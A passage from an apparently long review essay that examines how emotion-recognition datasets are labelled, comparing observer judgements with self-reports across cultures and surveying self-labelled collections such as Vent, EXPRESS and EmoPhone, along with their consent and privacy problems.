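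In 2015, however, Daniel Faso, Noah Sasson and Amy Pinkham had 38 women judge the facial expressions of six autistic and six non-autistic adults. The women rated the autistic adults' expressions as more intense and less natural, but identified them more accurately, mainly because of the angry faces. With only six people in each group, a few very expressive individuals could have produced the result. The women only had to name an emotion, while Sheppard's viewers had to work out what had happened to someone, which is closer to what people do in daily life.

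Using self-reports instead of observers' labels would only partly solve this problem for autistic people, because roughly 40% to 50% of them score as alexithymic and may struggle to name what they feel. Both kinds of label are likely to be less accurate than average for this group, and a model trained on either could misclassify their emotions more often than most people's.

### GoEmotions and its audits

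These problems arise in ordinary labelling projects such as GoEmotions, which a team led by Dorottya Demszky at Google published in 2020. The dataset contains about 58,000 English Reddit comments from 2005 to early 2019. The team kept comments of 3 to 30 tokens and removed much of the vulgar and offensive material. It used a model trained on a pilot batch to reduce the share of neutral comments, much as the MSP-Podcast team did with speech.

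Raters saw each Reddit comment without its thread or the name of the forum. They had a list of 27 emotions and had to pick every one they thought the writer was expressing, or mark the comment neutral. All 82 raters were native English speakers living in India, while many Reddit users are American.

Three raters labelled each comment, and the team added two more when no two agreed on any emotion. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but the extra raters and the option to choose several emotions made such agreement more likely. Three or more agreed on a label for only 31%. Kappa averaged about 0.29, close to the 0.27 for IEMOCAP. Raters agreed most on gratitude, which people tend to state outright, and least on grief, which was also very rare.

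Surge AI ran the best-known audit of GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labeled by emotion, in 2022. Its workers checked 1,000 comments and judged 308 of the labels, or about 31%, to be wrong. The comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." was labeled "love", and one saying it was hard to be sad with a certain companion around was labeled "sadness". Surge attributed the errors to missing context and the raters' unfamiliarity with American slang and references.

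Surge sells data labelling, so it had a commercial reason to find that a Google dataset needed better labellers. With 1,000 comments, sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, so the judgement of what counts as wrong matters more. Workers who know they are looking for errors may find more of them. A fair test would have mixed in fresh labels from Surge's own workers without saying which were which. Still, the labels in the published examples are hard to defend. In one, the sarcasm about cold McDonald's is clear without the rest of the thread.

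In 2023, Daniel Yang and colleagues at the University of Southern California used a language model to write plausible missing context for comments whose labels didn't seem to fit. The labels matched the text better with this invented context. The researchers were promoting their own method, and a language model can probably invent a situation to justify almost any label. But their result suggests that some apparent labeling errors are reasonable guesses about ambiguous sentences.

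Both audits compared observers with other observers or with a language model. Nobody asked the Reddit users what they had felt or meant to express. Li and colleagues' study comes closest to doing this, since the people who wrote the posts labelled them using the GoEmotions list. Even observers from similar backgrounds missed most of the emotions the writers had selected. Those observers lived in the same country as the writers, unlike most GoEmotions raters, so a careful relabelling of GoEmotions by Americans might remove the glaring errors and still miss much of what the Reddit users had in mind.

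## What culture and language do to both kinds of label

Relabelling GoEmotions with American raters would help only if people read members of their own group better than outsiders do, an effect psychologists call the in-group advantage. The best-known review of it is Elfenbein and Ambady's 2002 meta-analysis, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*. It covered 87 articles and over 22,000 participants, according to *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a web page of notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*. People identified emotions better than chance in every kind of comparison, but they did better with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. The advantage was smaller between groups that lived in the same country, lived near each other or telephoned each other more.

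Members of a majority also judged minorities less accurately than minorities judged the majority. A project that recruits raters from a country's general population will therefore tend to mislabel that country's minorities most often, even if the raters vote on each label.

These experiments usually count an answer as accurate if it matches the emotion the researchers expected from the face. The advantage therefore mostly concerns expressed emotion, and doesn't show that people know better what their compatriots feel. Critics also pointed out that a fair test requires each group to judge the other's faces as well as its own. If Americans read American faces better than Japanese ones, and no Japanese raters take part, the American faces may just be clearer.

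Some researchers had attributed the in-group advantage to prejudice. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004), in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, showed pictures of faces from the United States, India and Japan to people in all three countries, each picture made from only the left or only the right side of a face. The advantage was larger for the left-sided pictures. Prejudice against foreigners should affect both versions alike, so part of the advantage probably comes from small differences in how people in each country move their faces. Laukka and Elfenbein (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, found the advantage in voices too, and it grew with the cultural distance between speaker and listener.

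### Sorting faces with and without emotion words

All of this assumes that people everywhere see the same few emotions in faces. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, tested that assumption with the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia who have little contact with Western culture. They gave 54 Himba villagers, and a group of Americans at a Boston museum, 36 photographs of actors posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness or a neutral face. Each participant sorted the photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile was feeling the same thing. Half of the participants heard a list of the six categories, in English or in the Himba dialect, before they started and again as they sorted.

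Without the emotion words, the Americans made separate piles for smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed the sad faces with the disgusted ones. The Himba also made separate piles for smiling and wide-eyed faces, but they mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. When asked what was in each pile, the Himba usually described actions, such as laughing or looking at something. On average, each Himba participant used 0.8 standard emotion words, compared with 4.5 for each American.

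With the words, the Americans' piles matched the six categories. The Himba's piles changed only slightly, and only the smiling and wide-eyed faces had a pile of their own.

Free sorting, in which people group faces without being given emotion words, is a hard test of the claim that expressions are universal. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a forum post, argues that a universal pattern could exist even if people don't sort faces into six emotions. Someone can sort photographs of dogs by colour and still be able to tell a poodle from a terrier. The post also objects that supplying the emotion words may teach people the categories. But the Himba who heard the words still didn't make the expected piles, which is harder to reconcile with universal expressions.

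Evidence from voices is mixed. An earlier study concluded that Himba and British people recognise the same emotions in sounds such as laughs and screams. Gendron and colleagues found in 2014 that Himba listeners did better than chance only when the wrong answer differed from the right one in valence alone. They could tell pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones but could not tell unpleasant emotions apart.

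A dataset of perceived emotion has to specify who the observers were, because "angry" may accurately describe how Americans see a scowl but poorly describe how a Himba villager sees it.

### Six million videos and one group of raters

A much larger study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, published in *Nature* by Alan Cowen and colleagues, found more similarity across cultures. Cowen and Prasad (2021) describe its method in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*.

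Raters labelled short YouTube clips, choosing from 28 kinds of facial expression. They had no training, examples or definitions, because the researchers wanted an ordinary person's impression. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that the raters were English speakers in India, like those who labelled GoEmotions, and gave 273,599 ratings to 186,744 clips. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the labels from the faces and kept the 16 expressions it predicted best.

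A second network then identified the setting, such as a wedding or a fireworks display, of three million videos filmed on mobile phones. The researchers measured how strongly each expression was associated with each setting in each of 12 world regions, and found that about 70% of the pattern was the same everywhere. The expression labelled "amusement" was common in videos of practical jokes, "awe" in videos of fireworks and "triumph" in videos of sporting events. To check that the faces had not influenced how the network classified the settings, the team repeated the analysis on three million more videos, identifying the settings from titles and descriptions alone. The result was similar but slightly weaker.

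Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study in *Nature*, told Scientific American that the raters all came from one culture and could choose only emotion words, such as "anger", not descriptions, such as "scowl". The network therefore learned what the raters inferred from the faces. In *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, also in Scientific American, she writes that nobody could check what, if anything, the people in the videos felt. Cowen agreed that the study did not infer feelings, and said the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

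Barrett's objection undermines the names of the expressions more than the pattern of where they occur. If the researchers had numbered the expressions instead of naming them, the one named "triumph" would still have turned up at sporting events in all 12 regions. But raters from elsewhere might have grouped the faces differently, and the study doesn't show whether a Brazilian would call another Brazilian's face triumphant. The raters also watched whole clips with one face highlighted, so a stadium in the background may have helped them choose "triumph". If so, the network may have learned to recognise faces that people make in stadiums, which would make part of the result circular.

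### Emotion words without equivalents

Self-reported labels avoid the problem of interpreting faces from another culture, but they still depend on vocabulary. Öhman notes that a concept may exist in only one language, and that one language may separate two emotions that another treats as one. Joshua Jackson and colleagues, who compared the emotion vocabulary of 2,474 languages in 2019, report that the Persian word *ænduh* covers both grief and regret, while a word in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers both grief and anxiety. If a speaker of each language picks the word translated as "grief" from a list, the label will mean something slightly different for each of them. The same problem affects ISEAR, for which people in 37 countries described events that had made them feel each of seven named emotions.

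Observers also have to choose words. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to photograph themselves copying facial expressions from 4,659 pictures and to judge what the person in each picture was feeling. Participants chose from 48 terms in English, Chinese, Amharic or Spanish. A neural network learned each country's answers separately, without being told which words were supposed to be equivalent. Two words matched in practice if people in different countries used them for the same facial movements.

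The network found 28 distinct kinds of expression, and 21 of them had much the same meaning in all six countries. One of the 21, which English speakers called negative surprise, matched the Amharic word that the researchers had used to translate "awe", but that word is close in meaning to "surprise". Anyone relying on the translated list would have counted the Ethiopians as disagreeing with the Americans when the two groups probably saw the same thing.

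The meaning of some expressions did vary by country. People in three countries associated one expression with awkwardness, while people in Ethiopia associated it with determination and people in Venezuela with craving. Of the variation in meaning, 63% was common to all six countries. The other 37% combines real differences, bad translations and sampling error, which Brooks and colleagues could not separate. The Ethiopian sample was small, with 149 people copying expressions and 78 more rating the copies.

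### When equal feelings get unequal numbers

People differ in how they use rating scales, so numeric ratings can be hard to compare across cultures even when translation isn't a problem. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that Japanese and Chinese students chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than American and Canadian students did, and that the Americans used the extremes most. In the data from *A new type of pictorial database*, Americans and Chinese people rated how pleasant 583 images were, and the Chinese averages were spread only about four-fifths as widely as the American ones. This could be a habit of avoiding extremes, but the images may also have affected the Chinese raters less.

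People also rate themselves by comparison with those around them. A woman who cries at weddings may call herself "very emotional" in one country and "average" in another. In 2002, Steven Heine and colleagues named this the reference-group effect. Experts on culture agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires in the different countries did not show it. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with. The studies measured traits and attitudes, not passing feelings. Momentary reports are probably less affected, because "I am an anxious person" invites comparison with other people much more than "How tense are you now?" does.

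Both habits break what psychologists call measurement invariance. A measure is invariant across groups if people with the same level of feeling give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of how a feeling becomes a rating is

report = a + b × feeling

Here a is a constant that raises or lowers every answer, and b is how far the answer moves when the feeling changes by one point. Suppose three groups watch the same three clips and feel the same about them. The first group reports its feelings as they are (a = 0, b = 1). The second stays near the middle of the seven-point scale (a = 2, b = 0.5). The third compares itself with very cheerful neighbours and marks everything a point lower (a = −1, b = 1).

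| Clip | Pleasantness felt by all three groups | First group's report | Second group's report | Third group's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

A researcher would conclude that the first group enjoyed the clips most. If the researcher then labelled every rating of 5 or more "positive", the first group would have two positive clips and the others one each, and a model would learn that clip B produces a different emotion in different countries.

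Researchers need b to be equal across groups before they can compare the size of changes, and both a and b to be equal before they can compare averages. They usually check by asking several questions about the same feeling and testing whether the answers relate to one another in the same way in each group. Many datasets include only one question per feeling, so researchers can't run this check on them. The check also misses a bias that affects every question equally, because such a bias looks the same as a real difference in feeling.

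Observers' ratings need the same check. In BRIGHTER, for instance, a different set of raters scores the texts in each language from 0 to 3, and one set may give a 2 where another would give a 1.

### The same clips in several countries

Researchers can show the same material to people in different countries. For their study of webcam reactions to short videos, Cowen and colleagues collected self-reports from 1,332 people who answered in English and 61 who answered in Japanese. For each emotion, they drew one person's rating of each video from each language group and correlated the two sets. They divided the result by the highest correlation possible given the disagreement within each group. A value near 1 means that two people from different groups agreed about as much as two people from the same group, even if agreement within each group was low.

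Agreement between the two groups was about 0.9 for many specific emotions, including 0.92 for amusement and 0.89 for joy. It was 0.74 for valence and −0.07 for arousal, so the groups did not agree at all about which videos were exciting. The valence and arousal figures rest on much less data, because only 118 people rated them and videos averaged less than one Japanese rating each.

Other studies also found problems with arousal ratings. On the 583 images, the average American and Chinese ratings correlated 0.94 for valence but only 0.28 for arousal. Americans tended to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant images as arousing, while Chinese arousal ratings changed linearly with valence. The two groups may have understood "arousal" differently. If so, using a numeric scale did not avoid the problem of translation.

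*What music makes us feel* (2020) compared how 1,591 Americans and 1,258 Chinese people responded to Western and Chinese music. The two groups mostly agreed on specific emotions but differed on arousal. They also differed on valence, unlike the people who rated the images. Cowen told ScienceBlog that people in different cultures could agree that a song was angry but disagree about whether that was a good feeling.

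Differences in task and media exposure may explain why valence crossed cultures better than specific emotions in the Himba studies but not in Cowen's. The Himba judged other people and only had to tell pleasant from unpleasant. Cowen's participants judged their own reactions and were compared on how pleasant they found each of thousands of videos, which is a finer distinction. They were also recruited online and had probably seen many of the same films and advertisements, so some of their agreement on specific emotions may come from shared media. The Himba had little exposure to such media.

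Reports of bodily sensations were also similar across cultures. *Bodily maps of musical sensations across cultures* asked Western and East Asian listeners where in the body they felt different kinds of music, and the two groups' maps correlated between 0.80 and 0.91. Listeners felt sad and scary songs mainly in the chest and head, and happy ones in the arms, legs and head. This fits Andreotta's view that people have more direct access to their sensations than to their emotions, though the maps are averages over many listeners and reveal little about any one person.

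None of these correlations can establish measurement invariance. The three groups in the invented example would correlate perfectly with one another even though their averages differ.

### What the remedies fix

Dataset builders can recruit raters from the speaker's own community, as the BRIGHTER team did for each of its languages. This removes errors caused by unfamiliar slang and facial expressions. It should also help raters judge how strongly someone feels. In the study of video reactions, expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan, so an American rater could easily mistake a Japanese viewer's delight for mild interest. But local raters still can't see hidden feelings, and they share local stereotypes. Matching observers to authors by age, gender and race made only a small difference in Li and colleagues'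 study.

People who label in their own language don't have to fit a feeling into a foreign word, but the dataset builder is left with lists of labels that don't match across languages. Brooks and colleagues solved this by matching words according to how people used them, which works only if people in every language label the same material. Private diaries have no shared material, so somebody still has to translate the labels or train a separate model for each language.

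Anchoring questions address differences in how people use a rating scale. People rate their own feelings and those of one or more imaginary characters, such as a man who has just missed the last train home. Gary King and colleagues used this method in 2004 for a political survey in which people in China had reported having more say in government than people in Mexico. Adjusting for how respondents rated the characters reversed that order.

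In the invented example, suppose the first group rates two characters 3 and 7, and the second group rates the same two 3.5 and 5.5. Two points on the second group's scale therefore equal four on the first group's, and the second group's average of 4.5 converts to 5, which is correct. The method assumes that people rate the characters the same way they rate themselves, and that both groups attribute the same feelings to each character. The second assumption is risky for emotions, because missing a train may be a catastrophe in one place and a minor inconvenience in another. Anchoring also doesn't help with emotion words that lack equivalents, and it makes every form longer, which is a serious burden when researchers prompt people several times a day.

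Comparing people only with themselves, as Park and colleagues did, takes less work. It removes the third group's constant bias, and dividing by the spread of each person's ratings also removes the second group's habit of staying near the middle. Cowen and colleagues did something similar with facial expressions, adjusting for each country instead of each person. A model trained to predict Americans' average reported feelings from their faces failed on Japanese faces, with a correlation of 0.01. After they rescaled each country's expressions to the same average and spread, the correlation rose to 0.67, not far below the 0.80 of a model trained on data from Japan.

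Such adjustments can also hide real differences between groups. *Music induces universal emotion-related psychophysiological responses* compared Canadian and Congolese Pygmy listeners. The Canadians' ratings of Western pieces ranged from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to exciting, while the Pygmy listeners rated nearly all of their own pieces as pleasant and exciting. If a researcher subtracted each listener's average rating, about half of the pieces that the Pygmy listeners rated as pleasant would be labelled "negative".

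## Datasets that collected first-person affect at scale

Comparing people only with themselves requires many self-reported labels from each person, and such labels used to be scarce. In *Demonstrating the Reliability of Self-Annotated Emotion Data*, Malko, Paris and colleagues (2021) searched two reviews of emotion datasets and found only one dataset labeled by the people who had felt the emotions. Larger collections now use the labels people attach to their own writing, prompt people through their phones, or record many people reacting to the same film clips.

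### Writing that comes with its author's label

The dataset in the reviews was ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, which covered 37 countries. In the 1990s, students recalled situations in which they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt, then answered questions about how they had judged each situation and reacted to it. *Distant supervision for emotion detection using Facebook reactions* (2016) reports about 3,000 respondents and 7,665 accounts. Seven accounts from each of 3,000 people would make 21,000, whereas 7,665 is exactly seven accounts from 1,095 people, so the file that language researchers use is probably only part of the survey.

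ISEAR respondents received an emotion word, such as "guilt", and described an event that fitted it, possibly from years earlier. Their accounts are therefore clear examples and leave out muddled or mild feelings. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a fixed list of seven emotions stops people from expressing subtler ones.

Twitter users can label their own emotions within seconds of writing by ending a tweet with a hashtag such as #sad. Researchers can treat the hashtag as the writer's label, a method called distant supervision. According to Malko and colleagues, the best result came from Muhammad Abdul-Mageed and Lyle Ungar, whose model scored an F1 of 0.96 on 1.6 million labelled tweets. Human readers rarely come close to that when they guess a writer's emotion, so the tweets were probably easy to classify. People who add #sad have often just written something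 plainly sad. Others use hashtags sarcastically, such as #happy after missing a train, and a program that collects hashtags will record these as sincere.

Vent, the social network in Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues' study, goes further by requiring users to pick a label from a menu. For *Sharing Emotions at Scale* (2019), Lykousas, Patsakis and colleagues logged the traffic between the app and the company's servers to learn how to request data, then downloaded the posts of every public profile they could find. The dataset has 33.6 million posts by 934,095 users, written between December 2013 and December 2018, and covers 705 emotions in 63 categories. Posts average 163 characters. Sixty percent of users posted fewer than ten times, and half used five emotions or fewer.

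Alongside emotions such as "Lonely" and "Furious", the menu also includes many labels that are not emotions, such as "Hungry", "Patriotic" and "Pawsome". Vent sold some categories inside the app and unlocked others for holidays. Users attached labels from the Valentine's Day 2017 set to more than 100,000 posts.

Malko and colleagues later got 107 million posts from the company, covering about 1.5 million users up to the end of 2019 and including private posts. That is about three times as many posts as Lykousas and colleagues had collected, in a dataset they described as complete for public profiles. One more year of posts doesn't seem enough to explain the difference, and neither do private accounts, which made up only 4% of the accounts Lykousas and colleagues found. Their download probably missed many public posts.

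### Do the labels on Vent fit the posts?

Malko and colleagues worried that people might choose labels carelessly. The app opens its menu at the category the user chose last time, so someone in a hurry can pick a label already on the screen. The researchers first narrowed the data to six categories (affection, anger, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), which cover 45.4% of posts. They also removed 258 accounts that posted like bots and everyone with fewer than 20 posts. They then tested the labels on the remaining posts, about 45 million, in four ways.

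They read 1,000 random posts and found only five in which the label clearly had nothing to do with feeling. Four were chain questionnaires and one was a user's profile. None of the writers mentioned using a default label, but this is weak evidence that none did, since few people who kept the default would mention it.

They then looked for words that an existing dictionary links to particular emotions. Words linked to sadness appeared in 42% of the posts labelled with a sad emotion and 23% of the happy ones. The words matched the labels, but only loosely. Words linked to joy appeared in 30% of the sad posts, and about three posts in ten contained no emotional word from the dictionary. Emojis showed a similar pattern. Angry faces, for example, were among the ten most common emojis only in posts labelled with anger.

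The researchers trained a language model to predict the emotion category from the text. It scored an F1 of 0.56, against 0.17 for random guessing and about 0.19 for counting emotional words. When they read 60 of its mistakes, they thought both the writer's label and the model's fitted the post in 45. One writer labeled "It seems I am always the problem" as anger, while the model predicted sadness. In nine of the 45, they preferred the model's label.

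Malko and colleagues conclude that the labels represent the author's state reasonably accurately. But all four of their checks compare the label with the text, so they are good evidence about expressed emotion and indirect evidence about felt emotion. If a cheerful user posts a gloomy song lyric and labels it "Sad", the label passes every check. An anger label on a post that reads only "Ahaa" would fail even though the user may be furious, and one such post is among the model's mistakes.

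### Labels taken from a sentence

In EXPRESS, a dataset built by Shu and colleagues, writers named their emotions in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The researchers searched Reddit for 271 emotion words and kept a post if the writer had used one in a phrase such as "I feel panicked" or "I am scared". They then hid the emotion word, which a model has to predict from the rest of the post. The dataset contains 33,679 posts from 6,930 Reddit forums, written between 2009 and 2024, and covers 251 emotions. The posts average 259 words, about eleven times the length of ISEAR's accounts.

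Letting people choose their own words gives finer labels, such as "demoralized" where a menu might offer only "sad". It also limits the dataset to people who name their feelings. This excludes someone who writes only that she has not slept since the phone call and keeps checking the door, and probably many people with alexithymia.

Shu and colleagues tested the writers' labels against expert opinion. They took 213 posts for which GPT-4o had guessed an emotion unlike the writer's and asked three emotion researchers which word fitted better, without telling them which was the writer's. A majority preferred the writer's word for 89 posts and the model's for 97, and judged the two equally good for five. The researchers split three ways on the other 22. Agreement among them was low, with a kappa of 0.21.

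The experts' choices in the 97 posts don't show that the writers were wrong about their own emotions. The experts judged which word suited the text, and often chose the model's because it was more specific or closer to a textbook definition. They chose the writer's word more often because it matched other details in the post. GPT-4o had read the same text and may have been answering much the same question, while the writers could draw on their own experience.

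### Is a feeling posted to an audience a private report?

People who label a Vent post "Lonely" usually want somebody to read it. Readers can respond with ready-made reactions such as "hug", "same" and "here for you", which gives users a reason to pick the label that will get the reaction they want. Some labels describe how the writer is treating the readers, not how the writer feels. For example, one post in Lykousas and colleagues' paper reassures everyone that it's okay to want attention and is labelled "Supportive", but its writer may have felt quite low.

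But an audience of strangers can also make people more honest. Vent asks for an email address but doesn't verify identities, so users can admit to things they would hide from friends, an employer or a researcher. They also post in the present tense, while they are having the feeling, which makes a post close to what Bar-On calls an avowal.

Malko and colleagues' data could help to settle whether an audience affects the labels people choose, since they contain private posts as well as public ones. If the same people chose noticeably different labels in private, the audience would be one likely reason, but people may also keep a post private because of what they feel. Without that comparison, it seems safest to treat these labels as records of the emotion that writers declared to their readers.

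### Prompting people through their phones

In experience sampling, people report their feelings privately, at moments the researcher chooses. In the largest collections, they answer only a few questions each time. The app Track Your Happiness prompts people during the day and asks how they feel right now, on a scale from very bad to very good. Its creator, Matthew Killingsworth, published a 2021 analysis of more than 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults. Mappiness, an iPhone app built by George MacKerron and Susana Mourato, asked people in Britain how happy, relaxed and awake they felt. Their 2013 paper used over a million answers from more than 20,000 users, who were younger and richer than the population as a whole.

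The phones recorded almost nothing from which a model could infer emotion. Mappiness recorded the user's location with each answer, and MacKerron and Mourato used this to find that people were happier in green places than in cities. A model trained on these answers could learn the same pattern, but not how a happy person's voice sounds or how their pulse behaves.

Researchers who want sensor or phone-use data alongside self-reports have to install logging software or hand out wristbands, which limits their samples to tens or hundreds of people. StudentLife followed 48 students at Dartmouth College for ten weeks in 2013, using a phone app that asked them to choose the photograph that best matched their mood. LifeSnaps gave smartwatches to 71 people in four European countries for about four months. K-EmoPhone collected 5,582 reports from 77 people in Korea in one week, or about ten per person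 per day.

DiversityOne has more than 350,000 self-reports, collected over four weeks from 782 students in eight countries, though many are diary entries about activities, meals and sleep. GLOBEM has phone and Fitbit data collected over four years from 497 people, some of whom took part more than once. Participants reported their mood and stress only weekly, which gives around 7,000 weekly reports at most. Some of the questionnaires cover the past week or more, so the answers are subject to recall errors.

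*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with more frequent labels, containing 53,139 reports from 282 students at one Korean university. The students took part in three rounds of about a month each between 2020 and 2022. They used their own Android phones, wore a Fitbit, and rated their valence, arousal, stress and how disturbed they were in their current activity. In the last round they also rated eight specific feelings, such as "cheerful" and "anxious".

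Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of prompts each year. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes every student got the planned number of prompts on each day of the study.

| Round | Prompts per day | Answers per day, on days with any | Share of all prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15 | 6.70 | 33% |
| 2021 | 12 | 6.99 | 56% |
| 2022 | 10 | 7.03 | 68% |

Students gave about seven answers a day whether the phone asked ten times or fifteen. The extra prompts don't seem to have produced more answers, though the comparison isn't a clean test because the rounds involved mostly different people and 2020 was an unusual year. The true response rates were probably lower, because the team had dropped 31 of its 328 recruits for answering too few prompts or recording too little sensor data. Even so, they compare well with the 16.5% that Singh and colleagues got from unpaid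 volunteers.

A momentary report also has to be matched to a stretch of signal. Zhang and colleagues summarise sensor readings from the 15 and 30 minutes before each prompt, along with longer periods. If a student got bad news two minutes before the prompt, nearly all of the 30-minute window was recorded while they were in a different mood. K-EmoPhone's questionnaire asked how long the emotion had lasted, so researchers can choose a window that fits.

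Another solution is to ask people about their emotions when a sensor detects a change in their body. One of the datasets that Azari and colleagues reanalysed came from 46 people who wore heart sensors for 14 days. Their phones prompted them when their heartbeat changed markedly and stayed changed while they weren't moving, and they described their emotion in their own words. The researchers could then use the 30 seconds on either side of the change. Because nobody was asked about emotions that came without such a change, such data can show which feelings go with a change in heartbeat, but not how often people have those feelings without one.

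Before giving the ratings to a model, Zhang and colleagues split each scale at its median into "high" and "low". When they test a model on a student's later reports, they use the median of that student's earlier ones, so a 2 for stress can count as "high" for someone who nearly always answers 1. They warn against reading these labels as measures of severity.

### Reactions to the same film clips

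Researchers who choose the stimulus can collect many labels quickly, and people report their feelings within seconds of having them. For *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, Cowen and Keltner (2017) had 853 people rate 2,185 short videos. One group watched 30 clips each and ticked any of 34 emotions they had felt. Another watched 12 clips each and rated them on 14 scales, such as valence, arousal and safety. Roughly 9 to 17 people answered each question about a clip, and Cowen and Keltner analysed the combined answers.

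Combining them changes what the label describes. A viewer's rating can be split into two parts:

rating = typical response to the clip + this viewer's departure from it

As more viewers rate a clip, their individual differences cancel out and the average settles on the typical response. That average describes the clip rather than any one viewer. Suppose five people rate the pleasantness of a spider video from 1 to 9. Two keep spiders and answer 8 and 9, and the others answer 1, 2 and 2. The average is 4.4, close to neutral, but nobody felt neutral.

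Viewers also reacted differently to real clips. Cowen and Keltner found significant agreement on at least one emotion for 75% of the videos, and on average 54% of viewers agreed, compared with 27% expected by chance. So a clip labelled "amusement" could easily have left almost half its viewers unamused. The label would still be useful to a company that recommends videos, but it would be a poor guide to whether the person now watching is amused, even though it came entirely from self-reports.

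The number in the title's "27 distinct categories" also describes differences between clips. It is how many separate ways the patterns of answers varied across the videos, and a person might be capable of more feelings or fewer. It also depends on the statistical method. When Azari and colleagues analysed the same answers, one method gave five components and another could not reliably reduce the 34 emotions to any smaller set. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* reports that Barrett and others suspect the original method favours whatever categories the researchers put in.

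Averaging across viewers has the same effect on facial expressions. In the later webcam study of the same clips, Cowen and colleagues found that one American viewer's expressions captured only 14.5% of the variance in the average viewer's expressions that was useful for predicting feelings. By their formula, averaging ten viewers would capture about 63%, and averaging fifty would capture about 89%.

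Hume-Reaction stores each person's answer with that person's recording, so its labels describe the people recorded. *The MuSe 2022 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge* (2022) describes 2,222 people who filmed themselves at home as they watched emotional videos, then picked what they had felt from 48 emotions and rated each from 0 to 100. *Integrating Holistic and Local Information to Estimate Emotional Reaction Intensity* (2023) reports 25,067 recordings, averaging 11.6 seconds, from 1,138 people in the United States and 1,084 in South Africa, the oldest aged 49. Hume AI, which released the data, used 1,841 emotional videos, so each video has about 14 reactions.

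Teams in the MuSe challenge had to predict how strongly each person said they had felt seven of the emotions. The recordings are less natural than the home setting suggests, since everyone knew the camera was on.

### What scale costs

The table puts the collections side by side. "Missing" covers only the most obvious gaps.

| Dataset | Size | Time from feeling to report | What comes with the label | Missing |
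|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | 7,665 accounts | Any length, from memory | The person's written account | Non-students; unclear or mild feelings |
| Vent, downloaded by Lykousas and colleagues | 33.6 million posts, 934,095 people | Seconds or minutes | Text, followers, reactions | Private accounts; moods nobody wanted to post |
| Vent, supplied to Malko and colleagues | 107 million posts, about 1.5 million people | Seconds or minutes | The same, plus comments and private posts | Moods nobody wanted to post |
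| EXPRESS | 33,679 posts | Usually short, as the phrases are in the present tense | A long post | People who don't name their feelings |
| Track Your Happiness (2021 analysis) | 1.7 million reports, 33,391 people | None | Answers to other questions | People without jobs |
| Mappiness (2013 analysis) | Over 1 million reports, over 20,000 people | None | Location | People without iPhones |
| StudentLife | 48 people, 10 weeks | None | Phone sensors | Everyone outside one college |
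| GLOBEM | 497 people, 10 weeks a year | A week or more | Phone and Fitbit data | Everyone outside one university |
| K-EmoPhone | 5,582 reports, 77 people | None | Phone and wristband data | Anyone without an Android phone |
| LifeSnaps | 71 people, about 4 months | Short | Smartwatch data | Most non-students |
| DiversityOne | Over 350,000 reports, 782 people | Short, apart from daily diaries | Phone sensors | Non-students; iPhone users |
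| EmoPhone | 53,139 reports, 282 people | None | Phone and Fitbit data | Non-students; iPhone users; people who rarely answered |
| Cowen and Keltner | 2,185 clips, 853 people | Seconds | The clip | Individual viewers, once averaged |
| Hume-Reaction | 25,067 recordings, 2,222 people | Seconds | Face and voice | People over 49 |

The two Vent collections include by far the most people, and their researchers did the least to ask for consent. Lykousas and colleagues reasoned that the posts were public because Vent's terms of service let other users view them for personal, non-commercial purposes. It is a stretch to say that a teenager who let other users read about her breakup under those terms had also agreed to join a dataset. Malko and colleagues had the company's cooperation and an ethics committee's approval, but their paper does not mention asking users for consent, and their data include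 posts that people had chosen to keep private.

Asking people to report their emotions is expensive. The EmoPhone team had to get informed consent from every student, supply Fitbits and keep participants answering for a month, and after three years it had 282 participants. Sun and colleagues paid £4.20 for each labelled story in CAREBench. Vent's users supplied millions of labels for free, for their own reasons.

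Emotional posts are also more sensitive than most training data. Vent users had marked more than 500,000 posts as sexually explicit, and others wrote about wanting to die. They also wrote about boyfriends, friends and parents, who had no say in it. Lykousas and colleagues removed names and links and released the text only on request. Malko and colleagues reworded the posts they quoted so that nobody could trace the writers. They released no data, so outsiders can't repeat their checks on the labels.

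Shu and colleagues, by contrast, released EXPRESS publicly on GitHub. Hiding one emotion word in a 259-word post does little to disguise the post, because anyone who pastes a sentence from it into a search engine has a fair chance of finding the original and the poster's username.

Participants in phone and wearable studies give consent, but these studies collect more about each person. From its second round, EmoPhone recorded keystroke events as well as heart rate and phone use. Some people will refuse to share this much data, and they may well differ emotionally from those who agree.

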